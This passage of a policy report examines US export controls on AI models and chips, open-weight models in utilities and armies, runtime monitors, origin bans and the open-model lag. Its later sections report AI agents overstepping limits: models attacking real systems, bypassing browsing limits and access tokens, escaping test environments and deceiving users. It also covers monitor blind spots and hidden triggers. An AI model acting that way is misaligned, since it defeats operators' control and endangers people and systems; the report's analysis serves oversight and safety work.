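In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule and not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the entry for weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, indicated in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on open models.

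### The order against Fable and Mythos

The first American export control on particular AI models applied to two hosted models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company of a licence requirement. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.

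The government's concern was misuse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress in July, but insisted that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk.

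Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Fable 5, the more widely used model, remained under the order a little longer. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS partially reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, which would put the reversal around the end of June.

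Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was an EAR section on items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how that section supports an order covering every foreign person, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it this way.

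The bigger dispute is whether using a hosted model is an export. A customer in Canada sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers technology or source code, and companies had relied on these opinions ever since. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

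Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by training its own model on the original's answers. With enough answers, the new model can gain some of the original's abilities, so the government could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which engineers can laboriously work out the source code. The deemed export rules still exclude object code, so the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into an export.

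Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology. Just Security similarly points out that a detailed plan for a missile guidance system is as dangerous from a chatbot as from a leaked document. This is a good argument for controlling the plan, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole, including their use for work such as summarising a maintenance manual.

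According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also plausibly rely on the published exclusion. That defence seems weaker, since Anthropic had sold access to the models but never released their weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

If the government's view prevails, BIS can cut foreign users off from a hosted model within a day but still can't restrict a published one. This makes errors harder to address, because a hosted provider can at least correct a fault for all its users. A foreign grid company that watched the June episode would have good reason to download an open model, even a slightly less accurate one. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 that month.

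The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not require their formal approval. BIS could therefore order the model withdrawn without asking the Energy Department how that would affect the power companies using it.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, so it covers hardware that Chinese companies use abroad. It also covers a data centre that buys chips for other customers and later switches to serving Chinese ones. Data centres already providing such service have 90 days to get a licence.

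This rule largely avoids the legal dispute over Fable. It requires a licence for the chip, which is clearly an item that someone can export, instead of treating the customer's remote session as an export.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites.

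That is a serious obstacle to training a leading model or serving one to millions of people, but a much smaller one to using a model. Even Kimi K3, which is very large, can run on less than a tenth of that many accelerators, and most models that a plant or headquarters would run need far fewer. A Chinese company could stay well below the threshold and still rent enough chips to run an assistant for a control room.

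The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts qualifying American companies but not local ones, so a Brazilian power company that wanted its own large AI server could now have to wait for a licence, even though it is not a military rival.

### Stopping a release

The published exclusion protects weights only once they are public. Before that, BIS could try to stop a release by sending the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, or it could add weights to the exclusion's exceptions, which already include encryption software and gun files. Either step would probably lead to a lawsuit.

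The courts would have to decide whether publishing weights is a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers this unclear and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because, although researchers study them, nobody can read a weights file and learn its author's ideas the way a programmer can with source code.

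Opponents of controls often cite the history of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so Netscape gave most foreign users a version of its browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying possible values. The government relaxed most of the limits in 2000. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the software security company Corgea, argues that the controls mainly hurt American companies, because determined adversaries could build strong encryption or buy it elsewhere.

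The controls also harmed people they were never aimed at. In 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked because many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption. An attacker could trick some browsers, including ones in the United States, into using it. A deliberately weakened AI model for foreign buyers could cause similar harm. Foreign utilities would get a less reliable assistant, and copies of it might still be running long after the policy ended.

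The comparison with encryption has limits, because a good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, while training a leading AI model takes a vast amount of computing power. Until someone publishes comparable weights, withholding a new model can therefore delay a rival in a way that withholding encryption could not.

China could end up doing more than the United States to limit open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials have not yet seen an unacceptable risk in models such as Kimi K3. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for security and control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem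 a more likely reason.

Under a Chinese ban, operators in other countries would stop receiving corrections and new versions. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raises this prospect as a question of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on others. A utility that had built its maintenance assistant on Qwen would still have its copy, but if someone found a serious fault in it, the utility would have to repair the fault itself or replace the model.

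### Five deployments

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to five users. Each uses its own servers to run either an open model or its own model.

| Deployment | Does a US export control apply? | Effect on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| US utility with US open weights | No | None |
| US utility with Chinese open weights | No, because this is an import | None |
| Allied army with US open weights | Not to the public weights, but possibly to an adapted version | A small fall if a licence requires useful tests |
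| Rival army with US open weights | Not to the weights, but to some American help | None, or a small rise |
| Rival army with its own weights | To American chips | Unclear |

When an American utility runs an American model, nothing leaves the country, so an export control could affect the utility only indirectly, by discouraging developers from publishing their next model. The utility would then have to keep its old version, switch to a hosted model or choose a foreign one. A hosted model might well make fewer mistakes, so a control could unintentionally reduce errors at some utilities. But it would increase errors at a nuclear plant that has to keep its documents on site, because the plant would be left with older models.

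Export controls don't apply when an American utility downloads Qwen, because the download is an import. In August 2026 some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. They objected that Chinese companies had distilled American models, which is a separate issue from technical failures such as Qwen confusing two breakers. A ban on domestic use would apply to the utility directly, but it would not be an export control.

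Export rules can even favour running a model locally. An engineer who pastes a controlled reactor drawing into a chatbot hosted in China is sending the drawing abroad, which may require a licence. If the plant runs the same Chinese model on its own server, the engineer can use it without exporting the drawing.

An allied army can also download American weights without a licence. A licence may be needed if an American contractor adapts the weights with military data, because the new version is unpublished and the State Department has separate rules for military items. Export controls have their best chance of reducing technical failures here, because the licence could require tests on the ally's own equipment.

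Licensing could also delay repairs. If the contractor discovers that the adapted model misreads the ally's radar reports, the ally needs the correction immediately. The EAR already have a licence exception that covers "software updates (bug fixes)", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software* (2016), and military models would need something similar. It is also unclear how far American developers can share their newest models with allies. The administration agreed a framework with AI companies in 2026 but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists sharing with foreign governments among the unanswered questions.

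US officials worry most about a rival military using American open-weight models, but export controls barely restrict this. ChatBIT's developers needed only publicly available weights, and the PLA can now use Chinese models instead.

The control on American help applies to part of this army, and it could make errors slightly more likely. Suppose an American engineer learns that a Chinese military intelligence unit sorts satellite warnings with an old version of Llama that mistakes a routine test signal for a missile launch. The engineer would need a licence to help the unit fix the fault, and BIS would probably refuse. Publishing the fault looks much safer legally, because public information generally falls outside the rules. It would also warn other users of the same version.

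A rival army with its own model needs chips, and American export controls restrict its supply. A shortage limits how many command posts get AI and gives the army a reason to use smaller models or compress its models further than their developers tested. Testing needs the same chips, so an army that can't spare a server for a few thousand practice runs will find out about some faults during operations.

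Nobody outside the PLA has the figures to judge whether this outweighs the benefit of fewer systems in use. The answer may also differ between uses. A shortage could easily keep a language model out of routine paperwork while a warning centre, which gets priority, receives the same compressed model a year too early.

### Where a control could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the stages that a user can't easily avoid. Under the present rules, the obvious candidates are advanced chips, services from Americans, and unpublished models.

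Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical. It warns that users will get around "any single point of control" and that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training and on access to running models. The two positions overlap, since Khawam also thinks controls work only in some places.

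To reduce errors as well, the government would have to attach reliability conditions to the licences it grants. BIS would need help judging whether a model meets them, because, as Kessler told Congress, the government's assessments of AI models come from CAISI, not BIS. Someone would also have to check that foreign buyers kept their promises, while BIS is asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

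Chip licences are a clumsy way to impose such a condition. If a data centre in Brazil needed a licence for a thousand advanced chips, BIS could require it to make any customer that controls a power grid test its models before using them. But the data centre may have thousands of customers and know little about what they do, while the Brazilian electricity regulator already knows who runs the grid. A small utility could also avoid the condition by not using a data centre, because a model like the one tested on the reactor operators' exam runs on a single workstation.

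Just Security has proposed reviewing open models individually instead of restricting them all. It argues that export controls would require developers to identify their users, which would defeat the purpose of an open release, and would do little about domestic misuse. Export controls would also do little about errors in domestic deployments, which include most American utilities that run open models. Reviewers could at least check each model for faults such as a broken template or a hidden trigger before anyone downloads it. This would help American dispatchers as much as foreign ones, and would not depend on an export.

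## Engineering and rules at the point of use

A reviewer who checks an open model before release can find a broken template, but can't know how the model will behave after a utility compresses it, fine-tunes it and connects it to circuit breakers. The utility decides what the connected model may do and what happens when it is wrong. Those decisions protect a repair crew in the same way whether the model is American or Chinese, open or hosted.

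The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models invent facts and may not be reliable enough.

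### Limiting what the model can do

The simplest protection is to give the model no way to operate equipment. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push copies of plant data out to the AI system, instead of giving it a standing connection into the control network. An assistant that only reads copies of the breaker positions can't open a breaker, though it can still give a dispatcher bad advice.

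If the model does propose actions, engineers can restrict it to an approved list and limit how far and how fast it may change anything. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, GPT-5 nano made a series of changes that together emptied a drum. A limit on the total change in an hour could have stopped them, even if a limit on each change might not have. Approvals should also expire, because a switching order that was safe at 14:00 may be dangerous at 14:20 if a crew has since arrived.

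### A monitor that fails differently

A runtime monitor for switching orders can be a short program with rules such as "never energise a line while a crew's lock is on its breaker". It reads the lock's status from a sensor and blocks any order that conflicts with it. Engineers can specify such a program and test nearly all its cases, so it could meet a safety integrity level that the AI model could not.

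Suppose the model proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 times and the monitor misses 1 percent of unsafe actions. If the monitor's misses are independent of the model's errors, one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe and gets through. If the monitor is instead blind to a tenth of the unsafe actions and misses 1 percent of the rest, the rate is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 9,000. The table shows how quickly a blind spot reduces the monitor's benefit.

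| Share of the model's errors that the monitor can't see | Unsafe actions that get through | Average gap at 20 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 14 years |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 7 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,000 | 15 months |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 3 months |

Improving the monitor outside its blind spot hardly helps. With a 10 percent blind spot, a monitor that caught every error it could see would still let through an error in one of every 10,000 proposals.

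When a monitor misses a model's mistake, the cause is often something the two share. If both read the maintenance database and somebody forgot to enter the crew's order, both will assume that nobody is working on the line. The lock on the breaker is a better source because the crew puts it there. Having the same model check its own work is even worse. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote the same mistake into a controller program and into the properties meant to test it.

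To measure what share of the model's errors the monitor misses, a utility needs to test it on errors the model actually made, because engineers who invent errors tend to think of ones the rules already cover. If the monitor stops all 300 of 300 real errors, the utility can be about 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. But a model that errs once in 1,000 trials needs about 300,000 trials to produce 300 errors. Hard cases or a weaker version of the model would produce errors faster, but those errors might be easier to catch.

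Monitors also block safe actions. If this one wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, a dispatcher who gets 20 proposed actions a day will see a false block about every five days and a justified one about every 50 days. With ten false blocks for each justified one, many dispatchers will override the monitor without much thought. The utility can reduce this risk by showing which rule the action broke and requiring a second person to approve an override.

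Some errors don't break any rule. For example, opening the wrong breaker may be electrically safe but still leave a hospital on backup power. If a model omits the important alarm from a summary, there is no proposed action for a monitor to block. This limitation is serious in a military headquarters, where a model mostly produces text and there may be no action to check until an officer has accepted its advice.

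### Fallback and refusal

Blocking an AI system's action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Leaving a power line disconnected is usually safe when a crew may be working on it, but when a cooling pump has to start, something else must be ready to start it if the AI system's command is blocked. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to update their existing safety procedures to cover the ways the AI system can fail.

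A manual fallback needs enough people. Suppose four dispatchers can each write five switching orders an hour by hand, and two dispatchers with an assistant can write the same 20. If the utility cuts the shift to two and the assistant fails during a storm, half the orders have to wait. The remaining staff may also be out of practice, which is another of CISA's concerns. Working one shift a month without the assistant would maintain their skills and show whether they can handle the work. The utility should include the cost of those shifts and the spare staff when it calculates the assistant's savings.

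Dispatchers also need time and authority to refuse. If checking an order takes five minutes and a new one arrives every three, dispatchers will soon stop checking properly. The utility can make the assistant hold each new order until the dispatcher has finished checking the last one. It can also make refusing as easy as accepting, and it should not judge dispatchers by how often they agree with the software.

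### Testing the copy that will run

CISA and its partners want operators to test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems with real controllers attached, and only then in production. At each stage, the utility should test exactly what it will install, including the compressed or fine-tuned weights, the template, the server software, the settings and the monitor. The developer's own results can't replace these tests, because Kimi K2's tool calls worked on Moonshot's servers but failed on others with the same weights.

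A useful extra stage is to run the assistant in the background on real requests. Dispatchers work without seeing its answers, and engineers later compare those answers with the dispatchers' decisions. A control room that gets 20 requests a day needs 150 days to collect 3,000 comparisons.

The utility should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. CISA's guidance is weakest on this point. It gives a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and "rare" false alarms. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure is surely worse, but the example sets no limit on how often the system may miss one. The agencies also ask for "sufficient testing" without suggesting how much is sufficient.

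Engineers need to test a system again when they change it after installation. Repeating the full test for a corrected template would take a lot of work and might lead them to delay the correction. A reasonable compromise is to run a short set of known hard cases after small changes and repeat the full test for new weights or a new level of quantisation.

### Records and incident reports

A utility can act on a warning about a model only if it knows it has that model. CISA and its partners advise buyers to demand a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and to ask where its AI models come from. For an open model, the list should name the original version and everyone who fine-tuned or compressed it, with a checksum for the file at each step. When a developer corrects a faulty template, the utility can then check the list to see whether it is affected.

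Existing lists may not identify who fine-tuned a model. The agencies note that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a supplier could probably meet the minimum without including that information. The NSA has since taken a broader view of the supply chain, which includes training data and outside services as well as models, software and hardware, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

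CISA's guidance also asks vendors to notify customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice. To do this, vendors need reports from users. The voluntary information-sharing scheme that the guidance recommends is for cybersecurity incidents, so users have no obvious place to report an error that no attacker caused.

The most valuable reports would be of near misses, which a monitor records as a by-product of blocking unsafe proposals. If 100 control rooms each handle 20 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, there will be about two unsafe proposals a day across all the rooms, and the monitors will block nearly all of them. Engineers who pooled those records could spot a model that confuses similar labels before anyone was hurt. The records would have to include the model version and the total number of requests. Without the total, the most widely used model would look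 the least safe.

### What the law requires

CISA's guidance is voluntary, but some American operators must follow older rules that apply whatever software they use. Nuclear plants need the regulator's approval for changes that more than minimally increase the risk of an accident, and operators of the main power grid must employ certified staff and maintain plans for restoring power. These rules set no maximum error rate for an AI assistant, and many water companies are not subject to them.

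The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The provider has to manage risks, document the system, record its activity and design it so that people can oversee it. A utility that uses the system has to assign trained people with the authority to intervene, keep the logs for at least six months and stop using the system if it appears dangerous. The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

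Open models get no exemption when they are used in high-risk systems. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a grid company that fine-tuned Qwen to protect its lines would be responsible for the result. Developers can't supervise downloaded copies, so it is sensible to put the duty on whoever knows what the copy is for.

The Act still has large gaps. A safety component is one that directly protects people or equipment, which excludes document search and probably many assistants that only advise. Providers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance. Systems already in service when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, which gives operators a reason to keep old versions unchanged. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the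 European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main American rule for weapons is directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims partly to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires that weapons be tested realistically and that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

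The directive binds the Pentagon but doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. A language model that recommends targets to an officer can therefore fall outside it, even if the officer approves nearly everything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes updating the definition so that the chain of software leading to a strike can count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends more modest changes, mainly because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

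On 5 June 2026, President Trump's directive on military AI gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update 3000.09. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the purposes included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. The latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023. In a letter, Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a quick revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgement. Some barriers may well be unnecessary, since a long review of every small correction could leave a known fault in the field. Cutting tests would be much harder to defend, given how much the models' crisis advice changed with wording and deadlines.

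Section 1513 of the defence act for 2026 orders security standards for military AI, which Lawfare reports will become conditions of procurement contracts. The standards cover cyber and physical security, so a model could meet them and still misidentify a ship. According to Legis1, section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models, and that team seems better placed to test for such errors.

### Banning models by origin

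The United States also bans some models because of their origin. Unlike export controls, these bans apply to the American user. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the Pentagon's ban, and Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the newest order.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it bans | Exceptions |
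|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | AI from DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Case-by-case waivers, including for research and counterterrorism |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek | – |
| Homeland Security order, dated July 2026 and published in October | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek and other companies' products built on it | Written exceptions; national security systems are outside the order |

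The Homeland Security order does not stop private companies from using DeepSeek (*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, The Korea Times, 2026), so most American utilities can still install it. But the defence ban requires Pentagon contractors, including utilities, to investigate the origin and ownership of the AI they use, according to the law firm Freshfields. Origin is difficult to trace when a model has been renamed, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls products built on DeepSeek a major tracking problem.

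The department's reasons mostly concern data. It warned that prompts could end up on servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain them, and that DeepSeek's phone app has serious security holes. Neither risk applies to model weights on an isolated server in a power plant. The department also said the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which could affect a local copy. It does not appear to have considered errors that a model might make for an honest user.

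They also play little part in the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed this as an attack on China's AI development. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information centre, passed the advisory on to utilities, but its *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) said the advisory lay outside their usual concerns because the recommendations were for AI developers.

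One recommendation could nevertheless cause technical failures. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. A utility that sends a hosted model thousands of similar switching tasks for an acceptance test might look like a distiller, so it should warn the provider first. If the tactic works as intended, some of the altered answers will also end up in the training data of Chinese open models and affect the control rooms that run those models.

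The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 comes closest to addressing infrastructure. In it, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China describe their investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

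It is fair to compare the difficulty of removing Chinese models with that of removing Huawei equipment, since a renamed model is even harder to trace than a radio on a mast. But the three companies studied used the models for jobs such as customer service, programming and stocktaking, so we can learn little from them about how often a Chinese model would confuse two circuit breakers.

A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its ordinary error rate. In the power-systems test described earlier, a small Qwen model did much better than a slightly larger but older Google one. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's older models, though both developers are Chinese. A ban on Chinese models could force a plant that needs a model on its own server to replace a well-tested one with an American one that makes more mistakes.

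The best argument for considering a model's origin is that tests can't find every fault. The chairmen point out that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. No test can rule out a hidden trigger, so a utility has to rely partly on trust in everyone who handled the model file, and it has good reason to trust a developer less if a hostile government has power over that developer. R1 wrote less secure code for customers in Tibet, which shows that a developer's politics can affect quality even if nobody planned it.

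A model's origin therefore deserves some weight where a hidden trigger could do great harm, as in a military command system or a model that can operate breakers. It matters much less for an offline search tool whose users can open the cited page. Even in high-risk systems, a monitor would protect against triggers from any source, including a careless American contractor. A utility that maintains good acceptance tests can also replace any model faster, so a later ban would cost less than removing Huawei equipment did.

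### Who is left out

Most American community water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people. Few can build a test rig with real controllers or review AI logs, and CISA's guidance is little use to a utility with two operators and a part-time manager. Mark Montgomery of FDD told Smalley that utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. That is harsh on the smallest utilities, which may have no money to spend. They would do better with a narrow product that is sold with a monitor and a manual override and that a state agency or a group of utilities has tested. Regulators could also let utilities recover the cost of testing through their rates.

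Secret programmes have the money and expertise, but outsiders can't see the results. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Publishing the details could help an enemy, but testers with security clearances who don't answer to the programme's managers could check the results and report error rates to Congress in private.

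None of these rules binds a foreign army. When the United States supplies an ally, it can require acceptance tests and monitors in the contract. This is simpler than attaching them to an export licence and also works for weights that need no licence. The United States has no such contract with the PLA, which could use CISA's public guidance to better monitor DeepSeek's over-aggressive target assignments but would have to choose to do so.

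## Decisions before release as open models approach the frontier

A developer that finds a fault in a model's weights before release has to correct only one file, whereas a correction issued after release reaches only some of the copies in use. Finding these faults before release matters more as open models become good enough for work that utilities and armies once used hosted models for.

### How far behind they are

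The size of the gap depends on who measures it and what they test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects several of the group's own similar estimates. Two assessments by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December.

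| Source and date | Ability tested | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
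| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were secret. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of two recent Claude models, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than an older Claude model on a test that CAISI wrote and kept private. A utility's old switching orders are also private, so the estimate of eight to ten months is the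 safer guide for a control room.

The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in July shows that a model can be capable of a task without doing it reliably. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20. The assessment was preliminary and the simulated network had no defenders, but a one-in-ten success rate is still enough to worry anyone the model might attack. The same rate would be far too low for an assistant that restores power.

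### What better models change about failure

A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but its operator may respond by giving it longer tasks. Suppose a model gets one step in 100 wrong, and its errors are independent. It completes a 10-step switching sequence correctly 90 percent of the time, while a model that gets one step in 1,000 wrong does so 99 percent of the time. If a utility then gives the better model 1,000-step jobs, such as planning a season of maintenance, it completes them without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. The model may correct some of its mistakes along the way, but it may also build on them.

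Longer tasks also delay human review. An agent that takes one action a minute and reports at the end of an eight-hour shift can take 480 actions before anyone checks the first. Operators also tend to give a trusted assistant more access, so an assistant that began by reading breaker positions may end up scheduling work on the breakers. The chance of an error per action falls while the harm from each error rises, so total harm could rise or fall.

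Some faults appear only when an agent has real access. A working network has forgotten passwords, old permissions and undocumented links that the builders of a test network did not think to include. An agent looking for a way to finish its job may find them.

The incidents of 2026 were largely of this kind. In one set, Anthropic's models were supposed to practise hacking in a closed simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic said the models stayed within their assigned exercises and were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. When it reran one case with clearer signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

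The milder cases may be more relevant to a utility. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around limits on its browsing tool, and reaching data that a fee or an access token was meant to protect. The company found little actual harm, but an agent that bypasses an access token might also bypass a maintenance crew's permit.

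Such behaviour is uncommon in tests, but it is not a one-off. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Kimi K3, an open model, also got out of its test environment, according to Tech Policy Press, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

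### Who would notice

Anthropic could look for further cases because it had the transcripts. It searched 481 million of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and told the affected organisations what had happened. If an open model had done the same things, the transcripts would have been on the servers of everyone who ran it, and its developer could not have searched them.

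Hosting a model allows the provider to detect problems, but doesn't guarantee that it will notice or disclose them. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company chose not to disclose the case because it resembled others it had already described. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two incidents OpenAI rated "critical" took months to become public.

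The people who run the wiki could see the edits. An agent on a plant's isolated network can't reach outsiders, which protects them, but then only the plant's staff can notice when it exceeds its instructions. If they keep no logs, they may see a tripped pump and never learn that the agent caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that both developers and deployers keep information for investigators, but with a downloaded model, the deployer has nearly all of that information.

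### Deciding model by model

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue against a single rule for all models with public weights, because the models differ so much. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. They propose tiers of release, in which the developer's evidence of safety determines how open a model may be. A developer might give some users conditional access to a capable model whose weights are not yet fit for public release, and would withhold the model where there is a credible threat of misuse.

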